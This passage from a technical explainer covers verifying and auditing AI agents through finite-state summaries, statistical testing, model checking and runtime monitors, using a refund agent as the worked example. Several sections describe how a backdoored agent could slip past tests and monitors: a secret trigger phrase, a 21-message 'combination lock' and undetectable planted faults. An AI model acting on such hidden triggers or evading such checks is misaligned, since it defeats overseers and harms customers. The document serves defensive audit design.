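The last row measures difficulty against the length limit itself. If difficulty is instead measured against the number of digits in the limit, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The hardness proofs for encoders use hard attention, and *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* leaves open whether they extend to softmax.

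### What this means for a deployed model

A deployed language model computes with a fixed number of bits and reads at most one context window of text, so none of the undecidability results applies to it. It can receive only finitely many inputs, and a program could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (units of text), there are about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. NP-completeness does not rule out a solver that could avoid trying them one by one, as SAT solvers often do for logical formulas. But Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that while researchers have built verification tools for simpler feed-forward networks, and compare them at an annual competition, transformers still largely can't be verified. Existing methods for transformers are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to confirm a property that holds.

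The finite context window also applies only to the model, while an audit usually concerns an agent built around it. If the agent can save notes to files and read them later, its memory includes those files. In theory, a transformer with unlimited room for intermediate notes can run any computer program, which makes checking the summary undecidable again.

Exact checks become practical again for some restricted descriptions. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) works with C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can compute. Its programs count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and compare the counts. The refund agent whose verifications accumulate without limit has no finite summary, but a C-RASP program can recognise its valid sessions by checking that refunds never outnumber verifications.

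To compare two programs, the tool translates both into Lustre, a language for control software, and feeds them the same input. It then uses a model checker to try to prove that their outputs never differ. The problem is undecidable in general, so the model checker may never reach an answer, but learning and checking a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each benchmark.

Jiang and colleagues learn their programs from examples because existing methods for translating weights into programs work only for idealised transformers. Their proofs therefore compare one program with another, so an auditor would still have to test whether the program matches the trained network.

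### Random runs

An auditor who can only run the agent can still limit how often it disagrees with the summary. Suppose the auditor fixes the summary, runs the agent in $n$ independent sessions and finds no disagreement in any of them. If a share $p$ of all sessions contained a disagreement, this result would have probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

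The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about $3/n$. After 3,000 sessions the bound is 0.1%. To show that a disagreement occurs in at most one session in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million sessions. At ten cents per session, the cost rises from $300 to $300,000.

The $n$ in this formula is the number of sessions. Three thousand sessions of 50 steps contain 150,000 steps, but steps in the same session depend on each other, so the auditor can't use 150,000 as $n$. If one session contains a disagreement, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

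The auditor must also not use the test sessions to build or correct the summary. If a disagreement leads to a correction, the new version needs new sessions. Testing 100 candidate summaries on the same sessions and keeping one that passes raises the bound to about $7.6/n$, because testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck.

An agent that samples its actions needs a different comparison, since a single action can't contradict a summary that gives every action some probability. An auditor who can read the agent's action probabilities can compare them directly with the summary's at each step. Otherwise the auditor has to repeat the same history many times. Suppose the summary gives a refund rate of 90% after some history and the true rate is 93%. A standard test needs about 700 repetitions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the result applies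 only to that history.

### Why the bound holds only for the tested distribution

The $3/n$ bound applies to sessions drawn the same way as the test sessions. If no session is more than $c$ times as likely in deployment as in testing, the disagreement rate in deployment is at most $c$ times the rate in testing, so the bound becomes $3c/n$. With 3,000 test sessions and $c = 10$, the bound is 1%.

For an agent that faces the public, there is often no such $c$. The refund agent that pays without verification when a message contains a certain phrase may pass 3,000 tests in which nobody uses the phrase. But a customer who knows the phrase can use it in every session, and each of those sessions will then contain a disagreement. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, rare altered behaviour can be made computationally undetectable.

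Auditors can improve the test by choosing sessions deliberately. If account takeovers are rare but important, 3,000 sessions that each involve one give a bound of 0.1% for that group, while an ordinary sample of 3,000 might contain only three. This works for any situation the auditor thinks of and can produce, but the phrase in the refund example is dangerous because the auditor has no reason to try it.

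### Exhaustive tests

Tests can prove agreement on all histories if the auditor knows the maximum number of memory states the agent can have. M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Tsun Chow (1978) developed the standard procedure, a form of conformance testing. For each state of the summary, the auditor brings the agent to the corresponding point, tries every observation there, and then adds observations that reveal which state the agent has reached.

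In the refund controller, a request distinguishes U from V. If the agent is deterministic, starts afresh in each session and has at most two memory states, five sessions are enough:

- request, request
- other, request
- verified, request, request
- verified, other, request
- verified, verified, request

An agent that gives the controller's answers in all five sessions agrees with it on every history, however long. Such an agent answers a request differently at the start than after a verification, so it has at least two states, and therefore exactly two. The sessions cover all six combinations of state and observation, and the request at the end of each session shows which state the agent reached.

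Each additional state that the agent might have triples the number of sessions, because the tests must try all longer sequences before the final request. The auditor needs 1,215 sessions for five extra states, 295,245 for ten and about 17 billion for 20. In general, if the summary has $n$ states, the agent has at most $m$, and $I$ is the set of observations, the tests have to cover about

$$|I|^{\,m-n+1}$$

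sequences. With three observations and 20 extra states, that is $3^{21}$, or about $10^{10}$.

Choosing better tests can't avoid this growth. An agent can use 20 extra states like a combination lock. It acts exactly like the summary unless it receives a particular sequence of 21 observations, and then it takes a wrong action on the last one. Each of the $3^{21}$ possible sequences gives a different agent, and the tests can't rule out an agent if its sequence never occurs in them.

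Exhaustive tests therefore suit small controllers whose size the auditor knows from their design. For a trained network, the auditor usually has no useful limit on $m$. The 512 bits of hidden state in the earlier example give $m = 2^{512}$, and an assumption such as "at most ten extra states" is only a guess. An auditor who reports the result has to state the assumption with it. Tests of a language-model agent are also limited because they use only one message for each label. A test that sends "I want my money back" as its *request* doesn't show how the agent would respond to other wordings.

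### Testing against weighted automata

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a check that compares whole probability distributions. They note that a black-box method may need to query nearly every string up to some length to be right about all of them. They instead want to approximate a transformer with a weighted automaton, and to test statistically whether a model's outputs follow such an automaton. A weighted automaton is a finite machine with a number on each transition. It computes a string's value by multiplying the numbers along each path that reads the string and adding the products.

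The first step of the conversion is to show that a recurrent network can compute a single attention layer. The network reads the text once, keeping a running total of the attention weights and a running average of the values they apply to. The paper's final formula divides by the total once too often, but this is easy to correct. The construction fixes the query in advance. The query is the list of numbers that determines how much weight the current position gives to each earlier one. In a one-layer transformer without position codes, it depends only on the current token, so one recurrent network per token covers every case. In a deeper transformer, such as any current large language model, the query depends on the whole history, and the construction no longer works.

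The conversion then builds a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every beginning of a string and a column for every ending, each up to $\theta$ symbols long. Each cell holds the network's output on the beginning followed by the ending. The table resembles the one in L*, except that the number of states depends on the table's rank, which is the number of rows that are not weighted sums of other rows. If the rank is $r$, an automaton with $r$ states reproduces the network on all strings up to length $\theta$. If the rank is higher, the method keeps the $r$ strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest. The error on each string is then at most

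$$|f_A(w) - f_R(w)| \le C(\theta, |\Sigma|, r)\cdot \eta,$$

where $f_A$ and $f_R$ are the outputs of the automaton and the network, $\Sigma$ is the set of symbols, $\eta$ measures how much the method discarded, and $C$ is a polynomial factor that the paper does not spell out.

This bound applies to each string separately, and the errors can add up. With three symbols and $\theta = 20$, there are about 5.2 billion strings. If the bound allows an error of one in a billion on each, it allows a total error of 5.2, which is more than the maximum possible difference of 2 between any two probability distributions. To guarantee the accuracy of the whole distribution, the auditor would therefore have to establish a separate limit on the total error.

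The table grows exponentially with $\theta$. With three symbols and $\theta = 10$, it has 88,573 rows and about 7.8 billion cells, which is just manageable on a large computer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even $\theta = 2$ gives 2.5 billion rows and about $6 \times 10^{18}$ cells. Agarwal and colleagues call this a fundamental bottleneck and have not yet tried the method on a real transformer.

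The statistical test doesn't need the conversion, because it works with samples from any model and any weighted automaton the auditor supplies. It chooses a length that the automaton's strings rarely exceed, rejects the model if too many of its samples are longer, and compares the distributions of the remaining samples. An auditor could use it to compare an agent's labelled sessions with a Markov-chain summary. The paper's version needs corrections before anyone relies on it.

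No fixed number of samples can achieve the paper's stated guarantee that the algorithm accepts whenever the total difference is below $\varepsilon$ and rejects whenever it is above. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, no realistic sample can distinguish a difference of 0.0999 from one of 0.1001. The algorithm's steps support a weaker guarantee. It reliably rejects models only when the difference is above about $5\varepsilon/3$ and reliably accepts them only when the difference is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, with no guarantee in between.

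The formula for the cutoff length is also wrong. If a one-state automaton continues with probability 0.99 at each step, its strings have about 100 symbols on average. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a cutoff of one symbol, although 98% of the strings are longer. A correct cutoff would be about 340 symbols. With three labels, there are more than $10^{160}$ strings up to that length, and the number of samples the test needs grows almost in proportion to the number of strings.

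The test could still be useful for short sessions, but even then it needs many samples. With three labels and a cutoff of 20 steps, the paper's formula gives roughly 700 million samples at 95% confidence, up to an unknown constant factor. Even if the auditor collected that many and the model's total difference from the summary were at most 0.1, the probability of any particular kind of session could still differ by up to five percentage points. For a deterministic agent, three thousand random runs without a disagreement give a tighter bound.

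## Checking that the agent keeps a rule

Both the customer and the agent affect whether a session breaks a rule such as "no refund without a verification since the last refund". To check the rule, an auditor therefore combines the agent's summary with a model of the environment, including the customer, and runs a model checker on the result.

### Joining the summary to an environment

The combined model is called the product. Each of its states is a pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $q$ the memory state of the summary, so the product has at most $|S| \times |Q|$ states. If the environment has probabilities, the product is a Markov chain. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the probability of moving from $(s, q)$ to $(s', q')$, which in the notation used here is

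$$P(s', q' \mid s, q) = \delta(q' \mid q, z) \sum_a \lambda(a \mid q, z)\, T(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $z$ is the observation that the agent receives in state $s$.

If the environment is nondeterministic, the product is a Markov decision process in which the customer makes the open choices instead of the agent. *Model Repair Revamped* uses the standard definition, by which a rule holds in such a model only if it holds under every scheduler, meaning every way of making those choices. A scheduler can base its choices on the whole product state, including the agent's memory. The check therefore covers customers who know more than any real one could, so it may overestimate the risk from real customers.

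The rule needs its own small machine, here called the tracker. For refunds, the tracker records whether there has been a verification since the last refund, and it moves to a permanent violation state if the agent pays without one. The auditor cannot rely on the summary's memory state for this, because the summary may be able to enter a state named "verified" without any verification. Rules with deadlines need larger trackers. Wang and colleagues track "respond within $K$ steps" with a countdown of $K + 3$ states, so a deadline of 100 steps can make the product 103 times as large.

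### The risk in one session

Suppose that 99.9% of the shop's customers are genuine and 0.1% are fraudsters. A session has 50 messages, and the table gives the probability of each.

| Customer | request | other | verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, not yet verified | 0.1% | 79.9% | 20% |
| Genuine, verified earlier in the session | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Fraudster | 50% | 50% | never |

There are seven environment states, each consisting of a kind of customer and the current message. Combining them with the two memory states gives a product of at most 14 states, and adding the tracker gives at most 28, plus the violation state.

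Only ten of the 28 can occur for the correct summary, which starts in U. In all ten, the tracker reads yes when the memory state is V and no when it is U. The summary refunds only in V, so the probability of an unverified refund is exactly 0, whatever percentages are in the table.

The faulty two-state machine, which came from filling a blank cell the wrong way, has the same table but starts in V. It breaks the rule if a request arrives before the first verification. Let $v_h$ be the probability that this happens within $h$ messages from a genuine customer. The next message is a request with probability 0.001, and with probability 0.799 it changes nothing. Otherwise it is a verification, after which the machine keeps the rule for the rest of the session. Therefore

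$$v_h = 0.001 + 0.799\,v_{h-1}, \qquad v_0 = 0,$$

which gives $v_{50} = 0.498\%$. A fraudster almost certainly makes a request within 50 messages, so the overall risk is

$$0.999 \times 0.00498 + 0.001 \times 1 \approx 0.6\%,$$

or about six sessions in 1,000. Fraudsters cause a sixth of these violations although they are only a thousandth of the customers.

A log of 100 sessions has a 55% chance of containing no early request, which could explain the blank cell. In the nondeterministic version of the model, the faulty machine's risk is 100% because a customer may open with a request, while the correct summary's risk is still 0.

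### What the check costs

For a model that lists its states, these checks take polynomial time. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that once the strategy is fixed, model checkers can verify Markov chains with billions of states. If the environment has no probabilities, the checker only needs to search for a reachable violation. With probabilities, it solves a system of linear equations, one per state, or a linear program if the customer also has choices. For rules in linear temporal logic, the checker translates the rule into an automaton, which takes the place of the tracker. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the rule, but the rules in an audit are usually short.

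The environment is more often the obstacle, because the number of states in its model can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If the shop's model records whether each of 20 orders is open, verified or refunded, it has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, states, not counting the summary's states.

For such models, checking a controller that can loop is PSPACE-complete. Littman and colleagues show that the same task is PL-complete when the model lists its states. PL is a class inside P whose problems can be solved with random choices and logarithmic memory. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) uses this result to prove that the first problem is in PSPACE. A description of size $n$ gives at most $c^n$ states for some constant $c$, and the logarithm of $c^n$ is proportional to $n$, so the logarithmic-memory method needs only memory polynomial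 in $n$, though it may take exponential time.

A smaller summary does little about this. Halving $|Q|$ halves the product, but so does removing one yes/no variable from the environment, and it is usually easier to drop variables that cannot affect the rule. The simple form of the refund rule ignores order numbers, so the seven-state customer model is enough.

### Errors in the environment model

The faulty machine's result of 0.6% depends on the percentages, while the correct summary's result of 0 does not. If 5% of customers are fraudsters instead of 0.1%, the faulty machine's risk rises to 5.5%. An auditor who is unsure of the share of fraudsters should report the result for a range of values. Lexpop automates this for finite families of environment models, using PAYNT to find the model on which a controller does worst. The guarantee covers every model in the family but no others.

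Transitions missing from the environment model are more dangerous than wrong percentages. In the table above, fraudsters never produce the message *verified*. If some of them have forged receipts, the correct summary will refund them, and the tracker will report no violation because the rule concerns only the label *verified*, which was present. To check that only real buyers get money, the auditor has to add forgery to the environment and record in its state whether the customer is a real buyer. The environment model should also include labelling errors, such as reading "I'll send the receipt tomorrow" as *verified*.

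### From the summary to the agent

If the controller replaces the agent, the result applies directly to the system in use, as long as the environment model is accurate. The full result also applies if the agent stays in use and the summary agrees with the agent on all possible histories.

A violation found in the summary is easier to confirm on the agent than a proof of safety. When a rule fails, the model checker can return a session that breaks it, and the auditor can try that session on the agent. For the faulty machine, the session is a single request. If the agent pays, it has broken the rule, even if the summary is poor in other ways. If it asks for proof, the summary is wrong and needs correcting. If the agent samples its actions, the auditor may have to repeat the session many times to tell whether it breaks the rule.

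A proof of safety is worth less when the summary only approximates the agent. Say that after every history, the probabilities that the agent and the summary give to any set of actions differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For any event $E$ that an $H$-step session settles, such as an unverified refund,

$$\left|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{agent}}(E) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{summary}}(E)\right| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon.$$

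To prove this, we run the agent and the summary side by side and draw their actions together so that they match as often as possible. If the agent refunds with probability 3% and asks with 97%, while the summary has 2% and 98%, we can make the actions match 2% + 97% = 99% of the time. In general, the actions match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. When they match, the environment has the same distribution of next messages in both sessions, so we can use one draw for both. The two histories then stay identical, and the argument applies again at the next step. All $H$ actions therefore match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. The event can occur in one session and not in the other only if some action differs, which has probability at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$.

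Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for Markov chains whose states match up to $\varepsilon$, including chains with infinitely many states. They also show that no smaller general bound is possible. In their example, one chain never leaves its starting state, while the other leaves with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, so the probability that it has left within $k$ steps is exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. A refund agent could differ from its summary in the same way if it paid without verification with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and the summary never did.

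With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 50$, the bound is 4.9%, so the agent may break the rule in almost one session in 20 even if the summary has a risk of 0. This bound is too weak for a rule that may fail only once in a million sessions, which would require $\varepsilon$ to be at most about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Longer sessions raise the bound, which reaches 63% at 1,000 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the agent and the summary are both deterministic, they either agree completely or disagree completely after each history, so any $\varepsilon$ below 1 that holds after every history means they agree exactly.

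The auditor also has to measure $\varepsilon$ between the agent and the finished summary, not between the states merged along the way. Bian and Abate use a row of states to show what can go wrong under a weaker definition of closeness. Each state is within $\varepsilon$ of its neighbours, but the state at one end always leads to the goal and the state at the other end never does. The weaker definition groups the whole row together, so two starting states that count as close can have a 100% and a 0% chance of reaching the goal after only two steps. A summariser makes the same mistake if it merges states with refund rates of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, one neighbour at a time.

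### Average errors

Tests usually estimate the average of $\varepsilon$ over sampled histories rather than its maximum, and the formula $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$ doesn't hold for an average. Suppose each session has two steps, and the summary is always right at the first and always wrong at the second. The average error is 0.5, so the formula gives 75%, but every session contains a disagreement. The weaker bound $H\varepsilon$ still holds if the average comes from the agent's own sessions. For 50 steps and an average of 0.001, this bound is 5%, close to the 4.9% that the formula gives.

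More seriously, like the bound from random runs, this one no longer holds for other customers. If the error is at most 0.001 after every history, even a malicious customer has at most a 4.9% chance per session of making the agent break the rule. But if the error only averages 0.001, the agent could differ completely from its summary in one step out of 1,000, and those may be the steps that contain a secret phrase.

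Measuring only the disagreements that affect the rule can lower $\varepsilon$ considerably, though it doesn't change how the bound grows with session length. If the summary is often wrong about greetings, for example, comparing all actions gives a large $\varepsilon$ that has nothing to do with refunds. For the refund rule, the auditor can merge all actions other than *refund* into one label and compare the refund rates only while the tracker reads *no*. The proof still works if the summary then copies the agent's choice among the merged actions, which is allowed because the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

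### Predicting violations during operation

A simpler safeguard for the refund rule is to have software around the agent run the tracker during each session and block any refund while the tracker reads "no". This needs no summary and works even if the agent is badly behaved, provided the labels are right. But blocking a single action is not always enough. By the time a car is about to hit another, there may be no safe action left, so a monitor must detect the danger earlier.

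ProbGuard, by Wang and colleagues, uses a learned model for this purpose. Domain experts choose a list of yes/no conditions, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for more than 10 minutes". Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs, adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, and turns the counts into a Markov chain. During operation, it looks up the current state and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.86 when an agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, ProbGuard adds the warning.

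They first tested it on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. The table summarises seven scenarios that end in a collision or a traffic violation, together with the false alarms in separate safe runs.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
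| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning is unimpressive because at that threshold the monitor also raises an alarm in every safe scenario. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more useful, although three of the seven warnings come less than a second before the violation. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, and the shortest warning is a tenth of that, so it would arrive too late to help.

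In the second test, a language-model agent (GPT-4o-mini) did household tasks in a simulator.

| Response to a predicted violation | $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

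Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevents 38 unsafe runs per hundred, but the agent completes 49 fewer tasks. With a warning instead, 27 unsafe runs are prevented and the agent completes only 12 fewer tasks, which is a much better trade-off. Some of this benefit may come simply from reminding the agent of the safety rule. A comparison with the same reminder at fixed intervals would show how much the predictions contribute. ProbGuard adds little delay because it can calculate the probabilities for all states in advance and then needs less than 50 milliseconds per decision.

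Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. By their own analysis, estimating the probability of a violation to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving tests, and 530 to about 100,000 in the household tests under a stricter standard. The driving figures are lower partly because the researchers dropped the added counts there, so any transition that never occurred in the data has a probability of zero in the chain.

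More runs would not fix a bad choice of states. The chain assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors in this assumption. Cho and colleagues tried ProbGuard without hand-written conditions, using the label of the latest message as the state. Its AUROC for predicting failure averaged 0.641 over five datasets, compared with 0.817 for their own method, even though they reported the best of 20 settings for ProbGuard on each dataset. The comparison isn't quite a fair test of ProbGuard, because it measured prediction of failed tasks rather than violations of a stated safety rule. Still, the result suggests that much of ProbGuard's strength comes from the experts' conditions.

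Conditions taken from the rule may not be enough either. For the refund agent that pays when it reads a secret phrase, the natural condition is whether the customer has a valid verification. If the phrase turns up once in 10,000 steps, every unverified state in the chain has at least a 99.5% chance of staying safe for the next 50 steps. A threshold of 90% would never trigger a warning, even just after the customer has typed the phrase, because no condition records it.

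## Planning an audit within these limits

Unless P equals NP, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. A particular agent may still be easy to summarise, because NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of instances and an audit concerns only one agent or a few.

*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects results on how rarely a fast method can go wrong. If a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem made at most polynomially many errors at each input length, P would equal NP. An auditor therefore can't expect a fast method for such a problem to stay within a limit of, for example, $n^3$ errors, even though that limit allows a million errors among the roughly $10^{30}$ inputs of 100 bits. The same limit applies to the number of "don't know" answers from a method that gives them instead of guessing.

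These results bound the number of errors, but the share of errors can be tiny. For example, one can modify a hard problem to require a long row of ones after every real instance. Hardly any string then has the right form, so a method that always answers "no" is almost always right. A high success rate therefore means little unless the test instances resemble the agents the auditor will face.

### The case that general auditing is out of reach

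The broadest arguments rely on undecidability. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that for any verifier meant to decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, one can build a model on which the verifier fails. Usually, this model runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, so an auditor can count the states in a supplied table. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether there is a 100-state table that behaves the same way.

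Both arguments require unlimited memory, which a deployed model on its own does not have. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more careful claim that a general procedure for open-ended deployment is unlikely, while accepting that restricted systems may be easy to verify. The results for finite machines support this claim, since many of the problems are PSPACE-hard or worse.

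Worst cases also matter more when someone wants to hide misbehavior. Training is unlikely to accidentally produce an agent that misbehaves only after a secret sequence of 21 messages, but a malicious developer could build one on purpose.

### The case that particular agents are within reach

Optimists argue that finite-state summaries can be tractable in practice. A complete deterministic table is easy to minimise. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Most of the controllers that Bork and colleagues learned had fewer than four states. Cho and colleagues argue that language-model agents are tractable because they choose from a limited set of tools. Their datasets need only 6 to 42 labels, and knowing the previous label removes 51–68% of the uncertainty about the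 next one.

However, the labels alone determined the size of Cho and colleagues' machines, and Bork and colleagues started from strategies produced by a solver. Neither result shows that a large trained agent follows a small strategy.

An auditor also cannot be sure in advance that a solver will finish. Solvers' success on industrial formulas is often attributed to the formulas' structure, but the best-known measure of that structure correlates only moderately with solving time. The practical course is to run a solver and see whether it finishes.

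### Deciding for one kind of agent

The two positions are compatible because one is about all agents and the other about some. But they lead to different predictions about a particular kind of agent, such as customer-service agents with 20 tools. Three experiments would help decide between those predictions.

To check whether a small summary is possible, the auditor extracts summaries from more and more sessions and tracks the number of states. This requires a method such as Alergia, in which the labels do not fix that number. If the number levels off and the summaries continue to agree with new, longer sessions, that is evidence that a small summary exists. If the auditor keeps finding histories that all need different states, no small summary exists at the grade of faithfulness being tested.

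To measure how checking time grows, the auditor checks a series of agents that handle one order, two orders, three orders and so on. If the time doubles with each added order, a check that takes a minute for five orders will take about three weeks for 20.

**Planted faults.** The developer trains some copies of the agent with a known fault, such as paying when a message contains a certain phrase, mixes them with clean copies, and gives them all to the audit team. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, requires auditors to report both the share of faults caught and the share of clean cases passed, or neither. An audit that catches 18 of 20 faulty agents is useless if it also flags 18 of 20 clean ones. This test covers only the kinds of fault that the developer thought to plant.

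### What the developer can supply

The developer has the weights and can run a long search, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the summary and the auditor to check it. Checking the rule against the summary then takes little computation.

For the refund rule, the developer can list the ten product states that can occur. The auditor then checks that the start state is on the list, that no listed state is a violation, and that every transition from a listed state leads to a listed state. If there are too many states to list, the developer can supply a formula instead, such as "whenever the memory state is V, there has been a verification since the last refund". Checking that every step preserves a formula is a coNP problem, which suits a SAT solver, whereas deciding from scratch whether a violation is reachable in such a model is PSPACE-complete. Some rules may need formulas that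 are too long to write down.

Probabilities work in a similar way. Take the faulty machine that starts in V, and suppose the developer claims that a genuine customer causes a violation in at most 0.5% of sessions, however long. The next message causes a violation with probability 0.001 and leaves everything unchanged with probability 0.799. The auditor calculates

$$0.001 + 0.799 \times 0.005 = 0.004995 < 0.005.$$

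Therefore, if the claim holds for sessions of some length, it also holds for sessions one message longer. Since it holds for empty sessions, it holds for sessions of every length. The auditor can show this without solving any equations.

Checking the summary against the agent still takes a lot of computation, even if the developer supplies the summary. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied a simpler task of this kind, which is to check a claim that certain inputs fix a model's decision whatever the other inputs are. This takes polynomial time for decision diagrams and single-layer networks but is coNP-complete for networks with several layers.

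More detailed evidence from the developer can make an audit easier. Simas shows that a supplied decomposition of a system, or a proof of its symmetries, can allow an audit to run in polynomial time, although someone has to find and validate it first. For a recurrent network, the developer could say which region of hidden states corresponds to U and which to V. The auditor would then check, for each region and observation, that the network outputs the right action and its hidden state moves to the right region. This replaces one question about all histories with six questions about single steps. Each can still be hard, but tools for verifying small networks already handle questions of this form.

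The auditor also needs to know where the developer's test data came from. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* requires the origin of every record, the population it came from, and any exclusions with the reasons for them. It grades the evidence as a whole by the weakest record the opinion depends on, and a named person who is free to withhold the opinion must sign it. Exclusions can change a result substantially. Suppose the developer reports 3,000 sessions without a disagreement but left out 40 that "timed out". If all 40 contained disagreements, the rate in the full sample was 1.3%, far above the 0.1% bound that 3,000 clean sessions seem to justify. It is safer for the auditor to choose the test sessions.

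For some rules, the developer can avoid the comparison by having the agent prove that each action is allowed. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes translating a policy into polynomial equations and attaching a short cryptographic proof to each action. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation, and the proof can keep the underlying data private. A bank could then refuse any refund without a proof of verification. The proposal is still an outline and leaves questions of specification and deployment open.

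A valid proof also doesn't show that the rule is the right one. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes this point about handwritten conditions, such as "the file's owner is the user". A refund based on a forged receipt could still have a valid proof.

### Building the agent for audit

A developer who expects an audit can make it much easier by limiting what the agent remembers and receives. Suppose the shop makes a new call to its language model for each message and passes it only the message's label and one stored bit. The model returns an action and a new value for the bit. With three labels and two bit values, there are six possible inputs. If the model is deterministic, the auditor can build the complete table by trying all six and recording the outputs.

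With this design, the model can't adapt its wording to a message it never reads, so a separate model without access to payments would have to write the replies. The labelling step still needs its own tests.

Withholding an input, such as the customer's nationality, also makes the coNP-complete check that Simas describes unnecessary, because the auditor can inspect the interface to confirm that the agent never receives that input.

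Networks with few possible inputs can be tested exhaustively. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that rounds the inputs to a finite grid, runs the network on every point and compares each output with a formal definition of the right answer. Lookup tables then override the wrong outputs, so no errors remain on the grid. A network that decides refunds from 30 yes/no facts has about a billion possible inputs. At a million inputs per second, testing them all takes 18 minutes, but with 50 facts it would take 36 years. The method also requires a right answer for every input, which a shop has for refund eligibility but not for conversation.

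A fixed set of tools limits the actions an agent can take, and the payment tool is a natural place to block unverified refunds. This check is more reliable than one that looks for suspicious text. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which detectors of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text an agent reads) did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context.

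The most thorough option is to deploy the extracted controller in place of the agent. For a language-model agent, the developer can have the controller decide about refunds and the language model handle the conversation.

### Narrowing the claim

A claim about everything the agent might do is much harder to establish than one limited to sessions of at most 50 messages, three labels, and a stated model of the customer. The developer should enforce these limits where possible. For example, if software ends every session after 50 messages, the auditor can ignore longer ones.

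However, restricting a claim to realistic inputs can make it harder to check. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies images as 0 or 1. A polynomial-time method can find a set of pixels that fixes the tree's decision and from which no pixel can be dropped. If only realistic images count, the method also needs a detector that recognises them, which may have to be a neural network. The set of pixels then depends on the detector as well, and finding it becomes NP-hard. An auditor should therefore describe the environment with a small explicit machine, such as the seven-state customer model, instead of a learned detector.

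Changing the question can also help. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 30 facts about an order determine a neural network's decisions. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare two versions of this question over a fixed set of past orders:

- For one order, the auditor looks for facts such that other orders sharing them usually get the same decision. Finding a set with no unnecessary facts is NP-hard.
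- For all the orders together, the auditor averages this agreement. Finding a set with no unnecessary facts then takes polynomial time, whatever the model.

The averaged version is easier because adding a fact never lowers the average agreement, so the auditor can drop facts one at a time and keep those whose removal would bring the average below the target. For a single order, adding a fact can lower the agreement because it may group the order with unusual ones. The polynomial-time answer is valid only for the orders in the dataset, and new customers may follow a different pattern.

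### Explaining the network by its parts

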